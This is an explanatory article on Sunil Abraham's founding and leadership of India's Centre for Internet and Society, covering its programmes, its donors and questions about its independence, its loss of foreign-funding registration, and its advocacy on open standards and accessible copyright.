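# Sunil Abraham and the building of the Centre for Internet and Society in India

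## Why was the Centre founded, and what did Abraham want it to study?

Sunil Abraham is an Indian technologist and policy researcher who co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) in Bangalore in 2008 and ran it until 2019. The Centre was a non-profit research body, separate from the Stanford centre with a similar name. Its staff studied how governments and companies make rules for the internet, wrote responses to draft Indian laws, argued at United Nations meetings for looser copyright rules and, from 2017, published on artificial intelligence.

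### Before the Centre

Abraham's degree was in industrial engineering, which had little to do with his later work. "I have never been trained to do what I'm able to do today," he told Sen (2014) in *Sunil Abraham*, a profile for the newspaper Mint. He entered the field through the voluntary sector. In 1998 T. Pradeep, founder of the non-governmental organisation Samuha, prompted him to start Mahiti, a firm that used free software (programs that anyone may run, study, change and pass on) to make computing cheaper and simpler for non-profits. The Sunil Abraham Project, a website devoted to his career, lists him as a co-founder of Mahiti and its director from 1998 to 2004.

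From June 2004 to June 2007, Abraham managed the International Open Source Network, a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) project that promoted free software and open standards in 42 Asia-Pacific countries. An open standard is a published technical specification that any supplier may build to, which keeps a government from depending on one company's products to use its own files. The work taught him how to draft policy for states. Sen reports that Moldova's parliament did not approve an open standards policy Abraham wrote for the country, but that a similar one he wrote for Iraq became law. In his last job before the Centre, he managed an electronic network of rural development projects until June 2008.

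According to the biography in the Centre for Internet and Society's 2017–18 annual report, the Ashoka fellowship for social entrepreneurs elected Abraham in 1999 to "explore the democratic potential of the Internet". Nine years later, the Centre used the same phrase in its mission, which was to help realise "the democratic potential of the Internet".

### Seven founders

The idea for the Centre was not Abraham's. Lawrence Liang, a legal researcher in Bangalore, brought it to him in 2008, and the philanthropist Anurag Dikshit put up the seed money. The founding papers are in the memorandum of association of the Centre for Internet and Society (2008), which includes a certificate of registration dated 4 July 2008. (The Centre's own first annual report puts the registration in August. The certificate is the better evidence.)

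Seven people signed, with Abraham as president, the researcher Achal Prabhala as vice-president, Liang as secretary, and Nishant Shah, a 27-year-old researcher on digital culture, as treasurer. The other three were Atul Ramachandra, a social worker; Subbiah Arunachalam, a 66-year-old retired scientist who had long campaigned for free access to research papers; and Vibodh Parthasarathi, who worked on media in New Delhi. The group leaned towards copyright and patents from the start. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Annual Report* for 2008–09 lists reform of intellectual property rights as the area of competence for Abraham, Prabhala and Liang.

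The memorandum gave the society broad aims. It would educate the Indian public about good, bad and neutral developments online, "especially from a citizen and consumer perspective". It would also train policymakers, run courses and conferences, promote use of the internet, and research a list of subjects that began with censorship and surveillance and included free software, open standards and intellectual property. The surviving text, which members amended in 2009, limits all activities to India to help keep the society's status as a public charity.

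The rules gave the president broad day-to-day powers under the direction of an elected board. He approved every payment, could hire staff and consultants, signed the society's letters and alone represented it in legal proceedings. By March 2010, different people held the posts of chief executive and chair. The Sunil Abraham Project's summary of the 2009–10 annual report lists Arunachalam as chairman and Abraham as executive director, attending the board as an invitee.

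### The concept note

A July 2008 concept note (Centre for Internet and Society, 2008) gives the clearest account of what the founders wanted to study. It carries no individual's name, so its arguments belong to the founding group rather than to Abraham alone, though some passages look like his. For example, a closing list of countries ripe for policy work extends well beyond India to Tajikistan, Saudi Arabia, Moldova, Malaysia and Bangladesh, and mentions a former UNDP colleague in the Malaysian government.

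The founders argued that print, radio, cassettes and television had each held democratic promise, and that companies and governments had restricted each one by technical, legal and commercial means. Civil society and universities had resisted. On the internet, the leading examples of that resistance were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group founded in 1990, and Harvard's Berkman Center, founded in 1998. Both, the founders wrote, "remain very US and Eurocentric in their perspective and interventions". The number of Indian internet users had grown from five million in 2000 to 39.2 million in early 2005, by figures that were already three years old. Many of them went online from street-corner cyber-cafés. The Indian laws that governed them had passed with very little public consultation and mostly served private companies.

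From there the founders set out six problems with internet policy in India and countries like it:

1. Policymakers pictured the internet as a space, a medium or a technology, and their rules varied with the picture.
2. They acted in reaction to industry lobbying, trade pressure from rich countries and public alarm, and rarely checked what earlier policies had achieved.
3. They put regulation ahead of wider use, which drew police and courts away from more important work and threatened a new "license-raj", the Indian term for an economy run by permits.
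4. Uneven literacy and research capacity made it hard to do research on the spot, and attitudes to cultural and political expression were more conservative.
5. Governments, religious groups and conservative parties demonised the internet with talk of terrorism, pornography and addiction, then proposed to restrict access and monitor users.
6. The law was old in spirit. The Information Technology Act of 2000 repeated the limits on speech in Article 19(2) of the Constitution and the thinking behind the Telegraph Act.

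The founders were stating a position more than analysing the problems. They gave examples, such as arbitrary website blocking and rules for cyber-café owners, but almost no evidence of how common or harmful any of the six problems was. The fourth also differs from the rest because it describes the conditions a researcher would face, and no policymaker could be blamed for it in the same way.

Their research agenda had an academic half and a policy half. In the academic half, they complained that social scientists either watched how users behaved online or assumed simple cause and effect, and relied on European and American theory that fitted Asian cities badly. They wanted histories of technology in Asia and new concepts for how the internet changes the relation between state and citizen. The vocabulary, which includes "techno-social subjectivities", is much less plain than Abraham's newspaper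 prose and probably came more from Shah, who became the Centre's director of research.

The founders sorted policy subjects by the attitude the Centre would take. It would celebrate free software, open standards, open access, anonymity and network neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike). It would criticise censorship, surveillance, hate speech, sexual exploitation and addiction. Less clear-cut subjects, including piracy, trade agreements, family life, and online divides of caste, class, religion and gender, would get "objective, evidence based research". In the entry on piracy, however, the founders told the Centre to "prove that piracy contributes to creativity, innovation, capacity building". They had plainly settled on a conclusion before the research began, which made the work on this subject advocacy.

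They were more sceptical about openness than one might expect from a group with Abraham's background. They saw free software and Creative Commons licences, with which authors permit reuse of their work, as workarounds that left unjust laws in place. They argued that these laws should be changed, since most people in developing countries were already breaking them. They also thought no one should force communities to share traditional knowledge while the rules on intellectual property stayed so unequal. The Centre would seek "less policy instead of more policy", because they believed that new policies create new property, then new poverty, new crimes and more enforcement. This aim is in tension with the note's requests, which include rules to put publicly funded software under free licences and to make government websites follow open standards.

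### The programmes

Over the next few years this long list settled into five policy programmes:

- Accessibility was work to let people with disabilities use books, websites and devices, through changes to copyright law and to government standards. The Centre for Internet and Society's annual report for 2013–14 puts at 70 million the number of Indians whose disabilities keep them from reading print.
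- Access to knowledge dealt with the harm that excessive copyright, patents and similar monopolies do to consumers, developing countries and innovation.
- Openness covered free and open-source software, open standards, open data, open access to research and open educational resources.
- Internet governance meant the study of how governments, companies, engineers and civil society make rules for the network. In its *June 2012 Bulletin* the Centre placed online privacy and freedom of speech under this heading.
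- Telecom dealt with broadband, rural coverage and spectrum, the radio frequencies that governments license to phone companies.

A sixth, Researchers at Work, housed the academic half of the agenda.

Not all of these existed at the beginning. In the first annual report, which covers the period to March 2009, Shah has a research portfolio and Abraham an advocacy portfolio. Shah's side started quickly, with six fellowship projects on subjects such as digital archives, censorship and the law on pornography. Abraham's covered accessibility, intellectual property, open access, open standards, free software and internet governance. Apart from conferences, the internet governance work consisted only of Rs 300,000 towards a film about Bangalore's cable industry and some tools for analysing Wikipedia.

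The concept note had no separate heading for accessibility and mentioned it only in the passages on open standards and copyright. Within nine months it came first in the advocacy portfolio, a lasting change in the Centre's priorities for which Nirmita Narasimhan, a programme manager, deserves much of the credit. She found that the agency that builds government websites had only a draft accessibility policy, went to Delhi to meet its officials, and came back with an invitation to help review it.

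The Centre took up telecom in 2009–10, largely through the work of Shyam Ponappa, one of its fellows and a newspaper columnist. The Sunil Abraham Project's summary of the 2010–11 report uses "access to knowledge" as a programme name in place of "intellectual property rights". The founders had named privacy as a right to defend in 2008, but the first privacy workshops, in Kolkata and Bangalore, appear under 2010–11 in the Centre's yearly summaries, *Read Our Annual Reports and Audit Reports*.

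The Centre opened its Delhi office because of its Wikipedia work. According to its annual report for 2012–13, the office opened after the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, made a two-year grant to support free knowledge in India, and the access to knowledge team then worked from both cities. A year later the Centre hired two programme officers and a consultant in Delhi for a project on restrictions on online speech.

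The Centre listed seven staff in March 2009, eleven in March 2010 and eighteen in its report for 2012–13. By March 2018 it had ten staff, but 58 people including consultants, several of whom held senior posts. Most of the people doing the Centre's research in its tenth year were therefore on contract.

### How Abraham ran it

Sen wrote that Abraham's core team was mostly lawyers, social scientists and mathematicians, and that colleagues described him as a workaholic who did not get in their way. Abraham called his method subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them. His example was Al Qaeda, whose name he translated as "the hub" (the usual translation is "the base"). A hub, he explained, connects the nodes of a network to one another. He added that he had no sympathy for what the organisation does. His other two models of management were Gandhi and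 Scott Adams, the Dilbert cartoonist.

The newspaper profile is friendly and therefore weak evidence of how the office ran, but the annual reports support it to a fair degree. Narasimhan led on accessibility, Arunachalam dealt with the science agencies on open access, and Ponappa sent the telecom regulator a detailed response of his own. Staff were also free to express their own opinions. In its 2017–18 report the Centre described "an almost unfailing resolution not to take institutional positions", which it said let staff work with both activists and industry. The Centre did regularly file comments with ministries in its own name, but Abraham's newspaper columns represented only his own views, and the Centre's website carried a disclaimer to that effect.

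Abraham gave Sen three principles for regulation: conservatism, forbearance and equivalence. Sen printed them without definitions. Abraham's columns and interviews from the same few years indicate what he probably meant, though he did not always use the same labels.

Conservatism seems to mean that the state should be slow to add rules and willing to drop old ones. In August 2012, rumours led people from India's north-east to flee several cities, and the government responded by blocking web pages. Abraham (2012) wrote afterwards, in *To Regulate Net Intermediaries or Not Is the Question*, that he was neither a regulatory hawk nor a dove. He thought the state should step in where citizens cannot protect their own interests and self-regulation falls short. He borrowed a "law of soft toys" from Rohan Samarajiva, founder of the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia, who had told his young daughter that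 Sri Lankan law obliged her to give a toy away whenever she got a new one. Abraham argued that regulators should likewise drop an old rule whenever they add one. This position is milder than the "less policy" of 2008, and in the same column he asked for much new regulation, including a privacy commissioner with power to investigate and fine companies.

He was strictest about speech. Abraham (2012) argued in the Economic Times that December that the state should censor only in "the rarest of rare circumstances", because censorship tends to backfire. When the government capped text messages at five a day during the same exodus, people moved to WhatsApp and BlackBerry Messenger, which the police found much harder to monitor.

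In an interview with Kapoor (2015), in *Net Neutrality*, Abraham said that regulators should begin with forbearance, which means deliberately leaving an activity alone. If that does not work, they should require companies to disclose what they are doing, then try to increase competition, and only then consider intrusive measures such as controlling prices. He said that any regulation should rest on evidence of harm.

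Abraham's closest text on equivalence is a 2015 column on network neutrality for DNA. One of the five principles it proposed was that "technologies and entities that are alike should be treated alike". Under this principle, a telecom company could not favour one service over a similar rival. Its effect depends on what counts as similar. For instance, an internet call and an ordinary phone call are alike to the person speaking but quite different to the company that carries them.

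## Who paid for the Centre, and did the money shape what it said?

In its first year the Centre had one donor, the Kusuma Trust, a charity that Anurag Dikshit co-founded. Madhukar (2014) wrote in *Worldwide Webmaster*, a profile for the Bangalore Mirror, that Dikshit had decided to invest $1 million in an internet research centre for India, and that Abraham's name then came up as the person to build it. In this account Dikshit took the initiative, whereas Sen credits Liang with the idea. Abraham told the Hindu in 2014 that Dikshit's funds had been "very vital".

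### The donor table

In *Sources of CIS Funding*, Pranesh Prakash (2011), one of the Centre's first four employees, listed its donors and the amount each had given. The Centre later extended the list to March 2013, by which time sixteen donors had given Rs 138,965,320, or roughly $2.8 million at the exchange rates of those years.

The Kusuma Trust gave Rs 91.2 million of this, or 66 per cent. Next came the Hans Foundation, which paid for disability work (Rs 14.1 million), the Wikimedia Foundation (Rs 11.1 million), the Dutch development organisation Hivos (Rs 7.7 million) and the Ford Foundation (Rs 4.5 million). The other eleven gave Rs 10.3 million between them. The Centre's dependence on the Trust fell every year:

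| Year to March | Kusuma Trust (Rs million) | All donors (Rs million) | Kusuma share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 100% |
| 2010 | 21.2 | 24.3 | 87% |
| 2011 | 22.2 | 32.4 | 69% |
| 2012 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 60% |
| 2013 | 23.3 | 51.0 | 46% |

The 2012 row corrects an error in the Centre's published figures. The published yearly totals add up to Rs 134.5 million, about Rs 4.5 million less than the published grand total. The gap matches the Ford Foundation's grant to within Rs 122, so whoever updated the table almost certainly forgot to add that grant to the 2012 total.

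In May 2013 the Centre held an exhibition in both its offices to show the public how it had spent its donors' money. The Centre for Internet and Society's *2013-14 Annual Report* puts the sum at Rs 13.13 crore (Rs 131.3 million). This third figure differs from the grand total by almost exactly the amount Hivos gave. Staff may have left Hivos out, but the match could be chance.

### What core funding allowed

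The Kusuma Trust's web page about its grants, *The Centre for Internet & Society*, covers a different period, June 2010 to August 2016, and gives a total of just over £1 million. The first £120,000 went to copyright reform and standards for accessible technology. Two further grants, totalling £928,860 between 2012 and 2016, paid for core costs and for new and continuing programmes.

These sums leave out the Rs 35.7 million that the Centre recorded from the Trust before April 2010. They are also well below the Rs 32.2 million it recorded over the next two years, which is several times the value of the £120,000 grant. Payments from an earlier grant may have continued into April and May 2010, just before the Trust's count begins.

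Core funding pays for an organisation's general costs, such as salaries and rent, rather than a specific project. It lets a research body keep lawyers on staff between projects, so they can respond to a draft law within a few weeks, when there is no time to find a sponsor. It also pays for work that nobody else will fund yet. Narasimhan had the accessibility programme running by March 2009, but its first large specialist donor, the Hans Foundation, does not appear in the table until 2012–13.

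Such money is hard to replace. The Trust's last grant ended in August 2016. In July 2018 the technology news site FactorDaily wrote, in its introduction to an interview with Abraham, that the Centre had recovered from a "near-death experience" caused by lack of funds. It didn't say when this happened, so it is plausible but unproven that the end of the Kusuma money was the cause. Later grants tended to be for particular subjects. For example, in October 2018 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, awarded $225,000 over two years for research on cyber policy. Hewlett added $115,000 for general costs in November 2020, after Abraham had left.

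### Why the Centre published the list

In 2011 the Centre was campaigning against new internet rules that it thought would limit free speech. A journalist from the Times Group then said that Gulshan Rai, head of the government's computer emergency response team, had told him that the Centre and the news site MediaNama were a front for Google. Rahul Bhatia set out the dispute in Open magazine that December. Both organisations denied the charge. When asked, Rai said "I have never met anybody", and the journalist had no recording, so it is uncertain whether Rai made the accusation.

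Prakash had published the donor list on 9 November, with a link to MediaNama's report on the affair. He wrote that news reports had presented the Centre's criticism of government policies as motivated by its funding, and that the list would show that donors did not dictate its positions. He added that the Centre was not opposed to corporate money, but took positions in the public interest, especially that of consumers and developing countries. Those interests sometimes matched those of multinational companies but often did not.

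The donor table contains no grant from Google in any of the five years, which answers the narrow charge. But it omits a looser tie. In April 2012 the Centre published a study by Rishabh Dara, which found that one set of the disputed rules had a chilling effect on free expression. The Sunil Abraham Project's summary of the 2012–13 annual report identifies Dara as a Google Policy Fellow. By 2013–14 the Centre was describing the fellowship, then in its third round, as a partnership with Google. It is unclear who paid the fellows. Dara's findings may well be right, but Google had an obvious interest in them.

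This disclosure was still generous by the standards of Indian think tanks. Prashant Reddy pointed out in Open Magazine that the Centre for Policy Research, whose president had called for NGOs to be transparent about their funding, published its donors' names without the amounts. Reddy also raised a harder question about foreign-funded think tanks in general: would an environmental group keep its European donors if it came out in favour of genetically modified food? If not, donors can influence public debate without dictating anything, by funding people who already agree with them. Prakash's reply does not address this possibility.

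### Testing the reply

Money clearly influenced what the Centre studied. The MacArthur Foundation gave Rs 9.3 million for research on the Indian government's restrictions on online speech. Privacy International, a British campaign group, gave Rs 6.9 million for work on surveillance between 2013 and 2015, when the Centre drafted a model privacy bill. Canada's International Development Research Centre gave Rs 24.1 million for a study of intellectual property and digital devices. The Centre was to use the results to support rules that "encourage, not inhibit" the spread of such devices, so the conclusion was set before the study began. But the founders had held much the same view in 2008, years before the grant.

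There is much less evidence that any donor changed the Centre's positions. Journalists' favourite example was Rohini Nilekani, whose husband, Nandan, led the project to give Indians a biometric identity number, Aadhaar. Abraham criticised Aadhaar for years. Sen called this "ironical", and FactorDaily placed her among the Centre's top donors. But the table lists only one gift from her, of Rs 500,000 in 2009–10, which is 0.4 per cent of the total and ranks her twelfth of the sixteen donors. Unless she gave far more after March 2013, the Centre risked very little money by criticising Aadhaar.

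The Wikimedia Foundation is a better test because its grants were large. In 2012–13 it supplied 22 per cent of the Centre's income. Two years later the Centre asked for Rs 18.4 million and received Rs 12 million, according to its *July 2014 Bulletin* (2014). Wikipedia also stood to gain from zero-rating, in which a phone company does not charge for the data used by chosen websites. It was one of the sites in Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to give Indians free access to a few online services. Abraham and his colleague Vidushi Marda acknowledged the conflict in a note to their Asian Age column, disclosing that the Centre received about $200,000 a year from the Foundation and that Free Basics featured Wikipedia.

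Abraham criticised the scheme anyway. In *Why Indians Are Turning Down Facebook's Free Internet*, Jaiswal (2016) quoted him describing it as a walled garden that gave users a tiny part of the web. He proposed a "leaky" version, in which people who used a zero-rated service would also receive a proportional amount of access to the whole internet. This would have hurt Facebook's plan while still allowing free access to Wikipedia. His proposal also fits the preference for light regulation that he expressed to Kapoor, so the grant is not needed to explain it.

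The Centre's staff disagreed about Free Basics. When asked for the Centre's view on network neutrality, Abraham told FactorDaily that it was "a collection of many positions". This range of views offers some protection against donors' influence, since no director could promise them a result. It also makes the Centre's independence harder to check, because a critic and a defender of the same company could both work there.

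### Money from Google and Facebook

Seven years after the first denials, the Centre was openly taking corporate money. It stated that Google India funded its reports on artificial intelligence in health care, manufacturing, governance and finance. The launch invitation for *AI* (Abraham, 2019), a policy brief on regulating the technology, carried the line "Supported by Google and Facebook". Both companies had a direct stake in the subject, which makes these grants a more serious test of independence than Nilekani's gift. In the brief, Abraham warned against both under-regulation and over-regulation.

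None of this contradicts what Prakash wrote in 2011, as he had not ruled out corporate funding. But the disclosure was poorer. The Centre's list of past donors for 2019–20 includes Facebook India, Google India, the investor Omidyar Network India and non-profits such as the Mozilla Foundation. It gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell what share of the year's income came from Google.

### The handover

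Abraham nearly left the Centre a year earlier than he did. In 2018 the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser, appointed him vice-president for leadership programmes. According to News India Times' *US-based Mozilla Foundation appoints Sunil Abraham to top role*, he was to start as an adviser, then move to Berlin full-time in January 2019 to run Mozilla's fellowships, awards and annual festival. The full-time move does not seem to have happened, as the invitation to the 27 September 2019 launch of his brief still listed him as the Centre's executive director. It is unclear why the plan changed.

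Sources differ on when his term ended. The Sunil Abraham Project gives November 2019, a month after he took up a professorship at ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands. *Sunil Abraham Joins Facebook India's Public Policy Team* (Jalan, 2020), a MediaNama report, also gives November but adds that he stayed on as interim executive director until Amber Sinha replaced him in March 2020. Sinha, a lawyer, had led the Centre's research on civil liberties and ran the Centre until June 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*.

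Tanveer Hasan A K, who was executive director by June 2024, had worked for both the recipient and the funder of the Wikimedia grant. Krishna's *CIS Team* lists him as a former manager of the Centre's access to knowledge project and a former employee of the Wikimedia Foundation, where his duties included allocating resources in South Asia.

In November 2018 the Centre published a statement about allegations concerning its workplace. It said it had brought in outside specialists to review the matter, trained staff, enlarged its internal complaints committee and issued guidelines on conduct towards interns.

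Abraham joined Facebook India in October 2020 as public policy director for data and emerging technology. The company said he would "lead and shape the company's stance" on technology policy in India, in a statement printed in The News Minute's *Facebook hires Sunil Abraham as public policy director*. The job covered privacy, consumer protection and AI, and included representing Facebook when governments in the region made policy on data and new technology. He started just over a year after the launch of the brief that Facebook had helped to fund. Neither Jalan nor The News Minute mentioned that funding or reported any link between it and the appointment.

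### The loss of foreign funding

The Centre's reliance on foreign grants gave the Indian government more power over it than any donor had. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA), a non-profit must register with the government to receive money from abroad and renew its registration regularly. Ghosh (2016), in *Under Modi Government, Foreign Funding of NGOs Has Come Down*, used Home Ministry data to show that this funding fell sharply after 2014, and quoted Abraham on what the cuts meant for institutions outside conventional development work.

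The Centre's foreign income was large and irregular. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Details of Quarterly Receipt of Foreign Contribution*, a return on a Home Ministry form, lists Rs 10.6 million for July to September 2018. The Centre's later returns list Rs 40.9 million for April to June 2019, Rs 6.8 million for the last quarter of that year, and Rs 38 million for July to September 2021, including Rs 10.3 million from the Wikimedia Foundation. Its return for the last three months of 2023 shows Rs 14 million from three American institutions, about two-thirds of it from the Mozilla Foundation.

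By April 2025 the Centre had lost its registration. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2025) covered the loss in *India cut off from Wiki money* for the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia volunteers write. They wrote that on 9 April the Centre announced it was halting its access to knowledge programme, which depended on Wikimedia grants, and that its team was looking for solutions. Two days earlier, the Wikimedia Foundation had cited "recent regulatory changes in India" for cancelling a separate grant to the Centre for a Wikipedia conference in Kochi.

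Other work seems to have stopped soon afterwards. In July 2026, the newest item on the Centre's home page was an event notice dated 29 April 2025.

The government turned down the Centre's application to renew its registration, and Bluerasberry and colleagues found no public information about why. The Home Ministry argues generally that it can reasonably expect organisations to comply with the Act. According to Amnesty International's *India* (2026), a statement opposing a further amendment, 21,933 organisations had lost their registrations by 26 March 2026, and groups working on free expression, minority rights, the environment and climate were among the worst affected. The Centre worked on free expression and often criticised the government, so it fits Amnesty's description. But this is weak evidence of why the ministry refused the Centre's renewal, because nearly 22,000 organisations lost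 their registrations.

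## How did the Centre try to change policy in India and abroad?

Money from all of the Centre's funders paid for a steady effort to change laws and official rules. Staff usually began with research. They sent written submissions when a ministry or regulator asked for comments, joined expert committees when the government invited them, and argued their case in newspapers throughout.

Much of the research was practical. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Annual Report 2012–13* describes a study in which Narasimhan and two co-authors tested 7,800 Indian government websites against an international accessibility standard. In June 2012 Abraham and two co-authors wrote a brief for the government in favour of unlicensed spectrum, which anyone may use without a permit, as a cheap way to connect remote areas. Staff also used the right to information law, for example to ask the telecom regulator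 and two state-owned phone companies about deep packet inspection, a technique for reading the contents of internet traffic.

Prakash joined a government group on privacy, and Abraham joined a sub-committee on a bill to regulate DNA profiling. The Centre also had a place on a high-level committee on electronic accessibility. In its annual report for 2013–14, the Centre counted about 170 media appearances that year.

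Some of the Centre's work left no public record. Abraham told Sen that governments often asked for help with copyright, information technology laws and international internet governance, but that most requests came "through back-channels and informally". This makes it hard to tell how much the Centre influenced a particular law. If a law matches one of its submissions, an official may have read the submission or taken private advice from the staff, but often many other groups were asking for the same thing.

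### Open standards for government records

In 2008 the National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the Indian government's computing, published a draft policy on open standards. The main issue was whether ministries could keep public records in file formats that a company owned and could charge for. The Centre was four months old when comments were due. Prakash wrote its response and Abraham signed it. Ten others also signed, including Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, and two people from the International Open Source Network, which Abraham had once managed.

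The draft policy was already close to what the Centre wanted. It required standards to be royalty-free, so that nobody would have to pay a patent owner to use them. Prakash called it progressive and suggested changes in *Response to the Draft National Policy on Open Standards for e-Governance* (2008). The most important change was to a clause that made patents free to use "for the life time of the standard", which the draft did not define. A standard can fall out of use while the patents on it are still in force, and their owner could then charge the government to open its own archives. Prakash asked for the patents to be free for as long as they lasted, with no right to withdraw the permission.

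NASSCOM, the trade association of the Indian software industry, wanted a looser policy. According to companies that contacted the Centre, it had asked the government to accept "reasonable and non-discriminatory" licences, under which a patent owner must offer everyone fair terms but may charge a royalty. It also wanted the policy to allow several standards for the same task. Prakash (2009) replied in *Second Response to Draft National Policy on Open Standards for e-Governance* that such licences do discriminate, because they prevent the development of free software, and that several incompatible standards defeat the purpose of a standard. He added that IBM, Sun and Red Hat had openly criticised NASSCOM's position.

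The next draft, in November 2009, moved towards NASSCOM. It asked only that standards should "preferably" be royalty-free. A year later the government reversed itself, and the Department of Information Technology's *Policy on Open Standards for e-Governance* (2010) made royalty-free standards the rule again. The Centre got its two broad demands, but few of its detailed ones:

| What the Centre asked for | Final policy |
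|---|---|
| No royalty-bearing standard to count as open | Adopted, but officials may use one temporarily if nothing better exists |
| One standard for each task | Adopted, with exceptions for additional standards that work with the first |
| Patents free for as long as they last | Not adopted: free "for the life time of the Standard" |
| Specifications free of charge | Not adopted: publishers may ask a nominal fee |
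| Review of temporary standards twice a year | Partly adopted: "regularly" |
| Government-made standards free of patents, with free sample software | Not adopted |
| A clause against companies that distort standard-setting | Not adopted |

The government's own drafts had contained both broad demands before the policy weakened in late 2009, so the Centre helped more to defend a good text than to improve it. The clause on patents, its most original proposal, remained unchanged through two years of consultation.

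Even the defence was a joint effort. In *Open standards policy in India*, Krishna republished a campaigner's account of how the free software groups had won. The campaigner credited academics who sat on government committees, sympathetic officials, friendly companies and more than six months spent persuading journalists to cover an "arcane" subject. The campaigner also named three civil society groups in a loose coalition, one of which was the Centre. *The standard is open, finally*, a report on the policy in the environmental magazine Down To Earth, quotes several of the campaigners but does not mention the Centre. Sen ranked the policy among the Centre's biggest achievements, which is reasonable only if one remembers that many others could also claim it.

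It was also uncertain how far officials would follow the policy. M. Arun of the Free Software Foundation told Down To Earth that officials in Kerala asked suppliers for Windows by name when they needed an operating system, and he feared that they would misuse the clause on temporary standards. But Prakash (2011), in *CIS Comments on the Interoperability Framework for e-Governance (Phase I)*, praised the first list's choice of 19 standards, 18 of them mandatory.

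### The disability exception in copyright law

Turning a printed book into audio or electronic text involves copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. In April 2010 the government introduced a bill that would waive this requirement for people with disabilities, but only for formats "specially designed" for them, such as Braille. For any other format, an organisation would need a compulsory licence, an order from the Copyright Board allowing it to use a work without the owner's consent. Only registered disability charities could apply for one.

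Dhar reported in *Disability rights groups oppose changes to Copyright Act* (2010) that disability groups were angry. Many blind people do not read Braille and rely on ordinary electronic text, which a screen reader speaks aloud. People with dyslexia or cerebral palsy have no special format.

On 31 May 2010 the Centre sent a parliamentary committee a long submission, *Civil Society Submission on Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 2010*, on behalf of 22 organisations. Prakash, Prabhala and Narasimhan signed it. They called the disability clauses "completely useless the way they are currently worded" and recommended Chile's approach, which is based on a copy's purpose, whatever its format. Anyone could then make an accessible copy for a disabled person without payment, as long as they did so non-commercially. Businesses would pay the copyright owner under a statutory licence, without first applying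 to the Board. The signatories argued that even if the Board met its target of two months per application, a blind schoolchild would wait two months for the licence and then longer for the book.

The committee came round to this view in November 2010, but probably not because of the submission. Prakash wrote in the Centre's *Problems Remain with Standing Committee's Report on Copyright Amendments* that the submission "was not tabled before the Standing Committee for reasons unknown to us".

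Other people had made the same case to the committee in person. They were led by Sam Taraporevala, of a Mumbai resource centre for blind people, and Rahul Cherian, the lawyer who founded Inclusive Planet, according to *A "Special" Copyright Victory for the Disabled* (2010), a post by one of the campaigners on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP. The committee members found their concerns "very genuine". They noted that even Braille production starts from an ordinary Word file, and urged the government to cover all accessible formats.

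Parliament amended the Copyright Act in May 2012. Under the new law, anyone may convert a work into "any accessible format" for a disabled person. Organisations may do so too if they make no profit and take reasonable steps to keep the copies out of the ordinary market. Businesses still need a licence for each title. This requirement is so onerous that Prakash (2012), in *Analysis of the Copyright (Amendment) Bill 2012*, doubted that the clause would be of much use.

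Prakash attributed the change to a campaign by "disability rights groups and public interest groups such as CIS", and he was right to put the disability groups first. *The Disability Exception and the Triumph of New Rights Advocacy* (2012), by Jacob (Rahul Cherian, under his full name), Taraporevala and Basheer, describes more than a decade of work, most of it before the Centre existed. A later post, SpicyIP's *An "Advocacy" Saga and the Inspiring Legacy of Rahul Cherian* (2013), names Cherian as the campaign's leader, lists Narasimhan and Liang among its prominent members, and thanks the government's copyright registrar for his support. The 2010 post had already given Cherian a leading part, which supports the 2013 account, a tribute that might be generous to him because he had died that February.

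Cherian was probably not a fellow at the Centre when he testified, since the Centre for Internet and Society's *Annual Report 2010–11* does not list him among its fellows. He was a fellow by 2012–13, and two people working on Inclusive Planet had desks in the Centre's office in 2010–11. The Centre's clearest contributions were Narasimhan's and Liang's work in the campaign and the help it gave to Inclusive Planet. Abraham signed neither the submission nor the analysis of the final law.

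The Centre's other recommendations were less successful. It had opposed legal protection for digital locks, the software that stops people copying a file, but Parliament introduced it. It had asked for shorter copyright terms, but Parliament extended protection for photographs from 60 years after publication to 60 years after the photographer's death. The Centre had also welcomed a clause confirming that people may import books lawfully sold abroad, which would have let Indian libraries buy foreign editions for blind readers. The committee wanted to keep the clause, but the government deleted it after pressure from a few publishers.

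A change in the law that matches a request may not have resulted from it, as one small success shows. The bill gave internet companies some protection for "transient and incidental" copies, such as those a network makes automatically as it passes on a file. The Centre asked Parliament to change "and" to "or", so that a copy would need to meet only one of the two conditions. The committee recommended this change, and it became law. But the Centre's submission had not been tabled, so the committee very likely got the idea elsewhere. The same provision also got worse from the Centre's point of view, because a company that received a complaint would have to block access for 21 days, up from 14 in the bill, and the complainant did not have to prove anything.

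### Marrakesh and the Internet Governance Forum

A national copyright exception does not let libraries send accessible books abroad. Because of copyright, Bookshare, an American online library with about 200,000 titles, could distribute only about 75,000 of them in Britain (Mishra, 2013, *WIPO Reaches Agreement on Treaty for Blind*). The World Blind Union and its allies sought a treaty to fix this through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents.

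Narasimhan represented the Centre at WIPO's copyright committee in Geneva in November 2010, and Prakash spoke there in 2012 and 2013. Outside groups can address the committee, but only governments negotiate. The Centre was one of many groups that spoke. In July 2012, for instance, Prakash endorsed the statements of six other organisations and reminded delegates that such groups had been speaking about the treaty since 2009 (Prakash 2012, *CIS's Statement at SCCR 24 on the Treaty for the Visually Impaired*).

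In June 2013, governments adopted the Marrakesh Treaty, which requires countries that join to allow accessible copies of published works and lets those copies cross borders. Prakash (2013), in *CIS's Closing Statement at Marrakesh on the Treaty for the Blind*, thanked the World Blind Union and the American group Knowledge Ecology International for reviving the issue. He said blind colleagues had led much of the Centre's work on it. Two months earlier, he had named Narasimhan and Anandhi Viswanathan as the Centre's blind staff members. Cherian helped draft the treaty as a legal adviser to the World Blind Union, which was probably the most direct influence anyone connected with the Centre had on the text.

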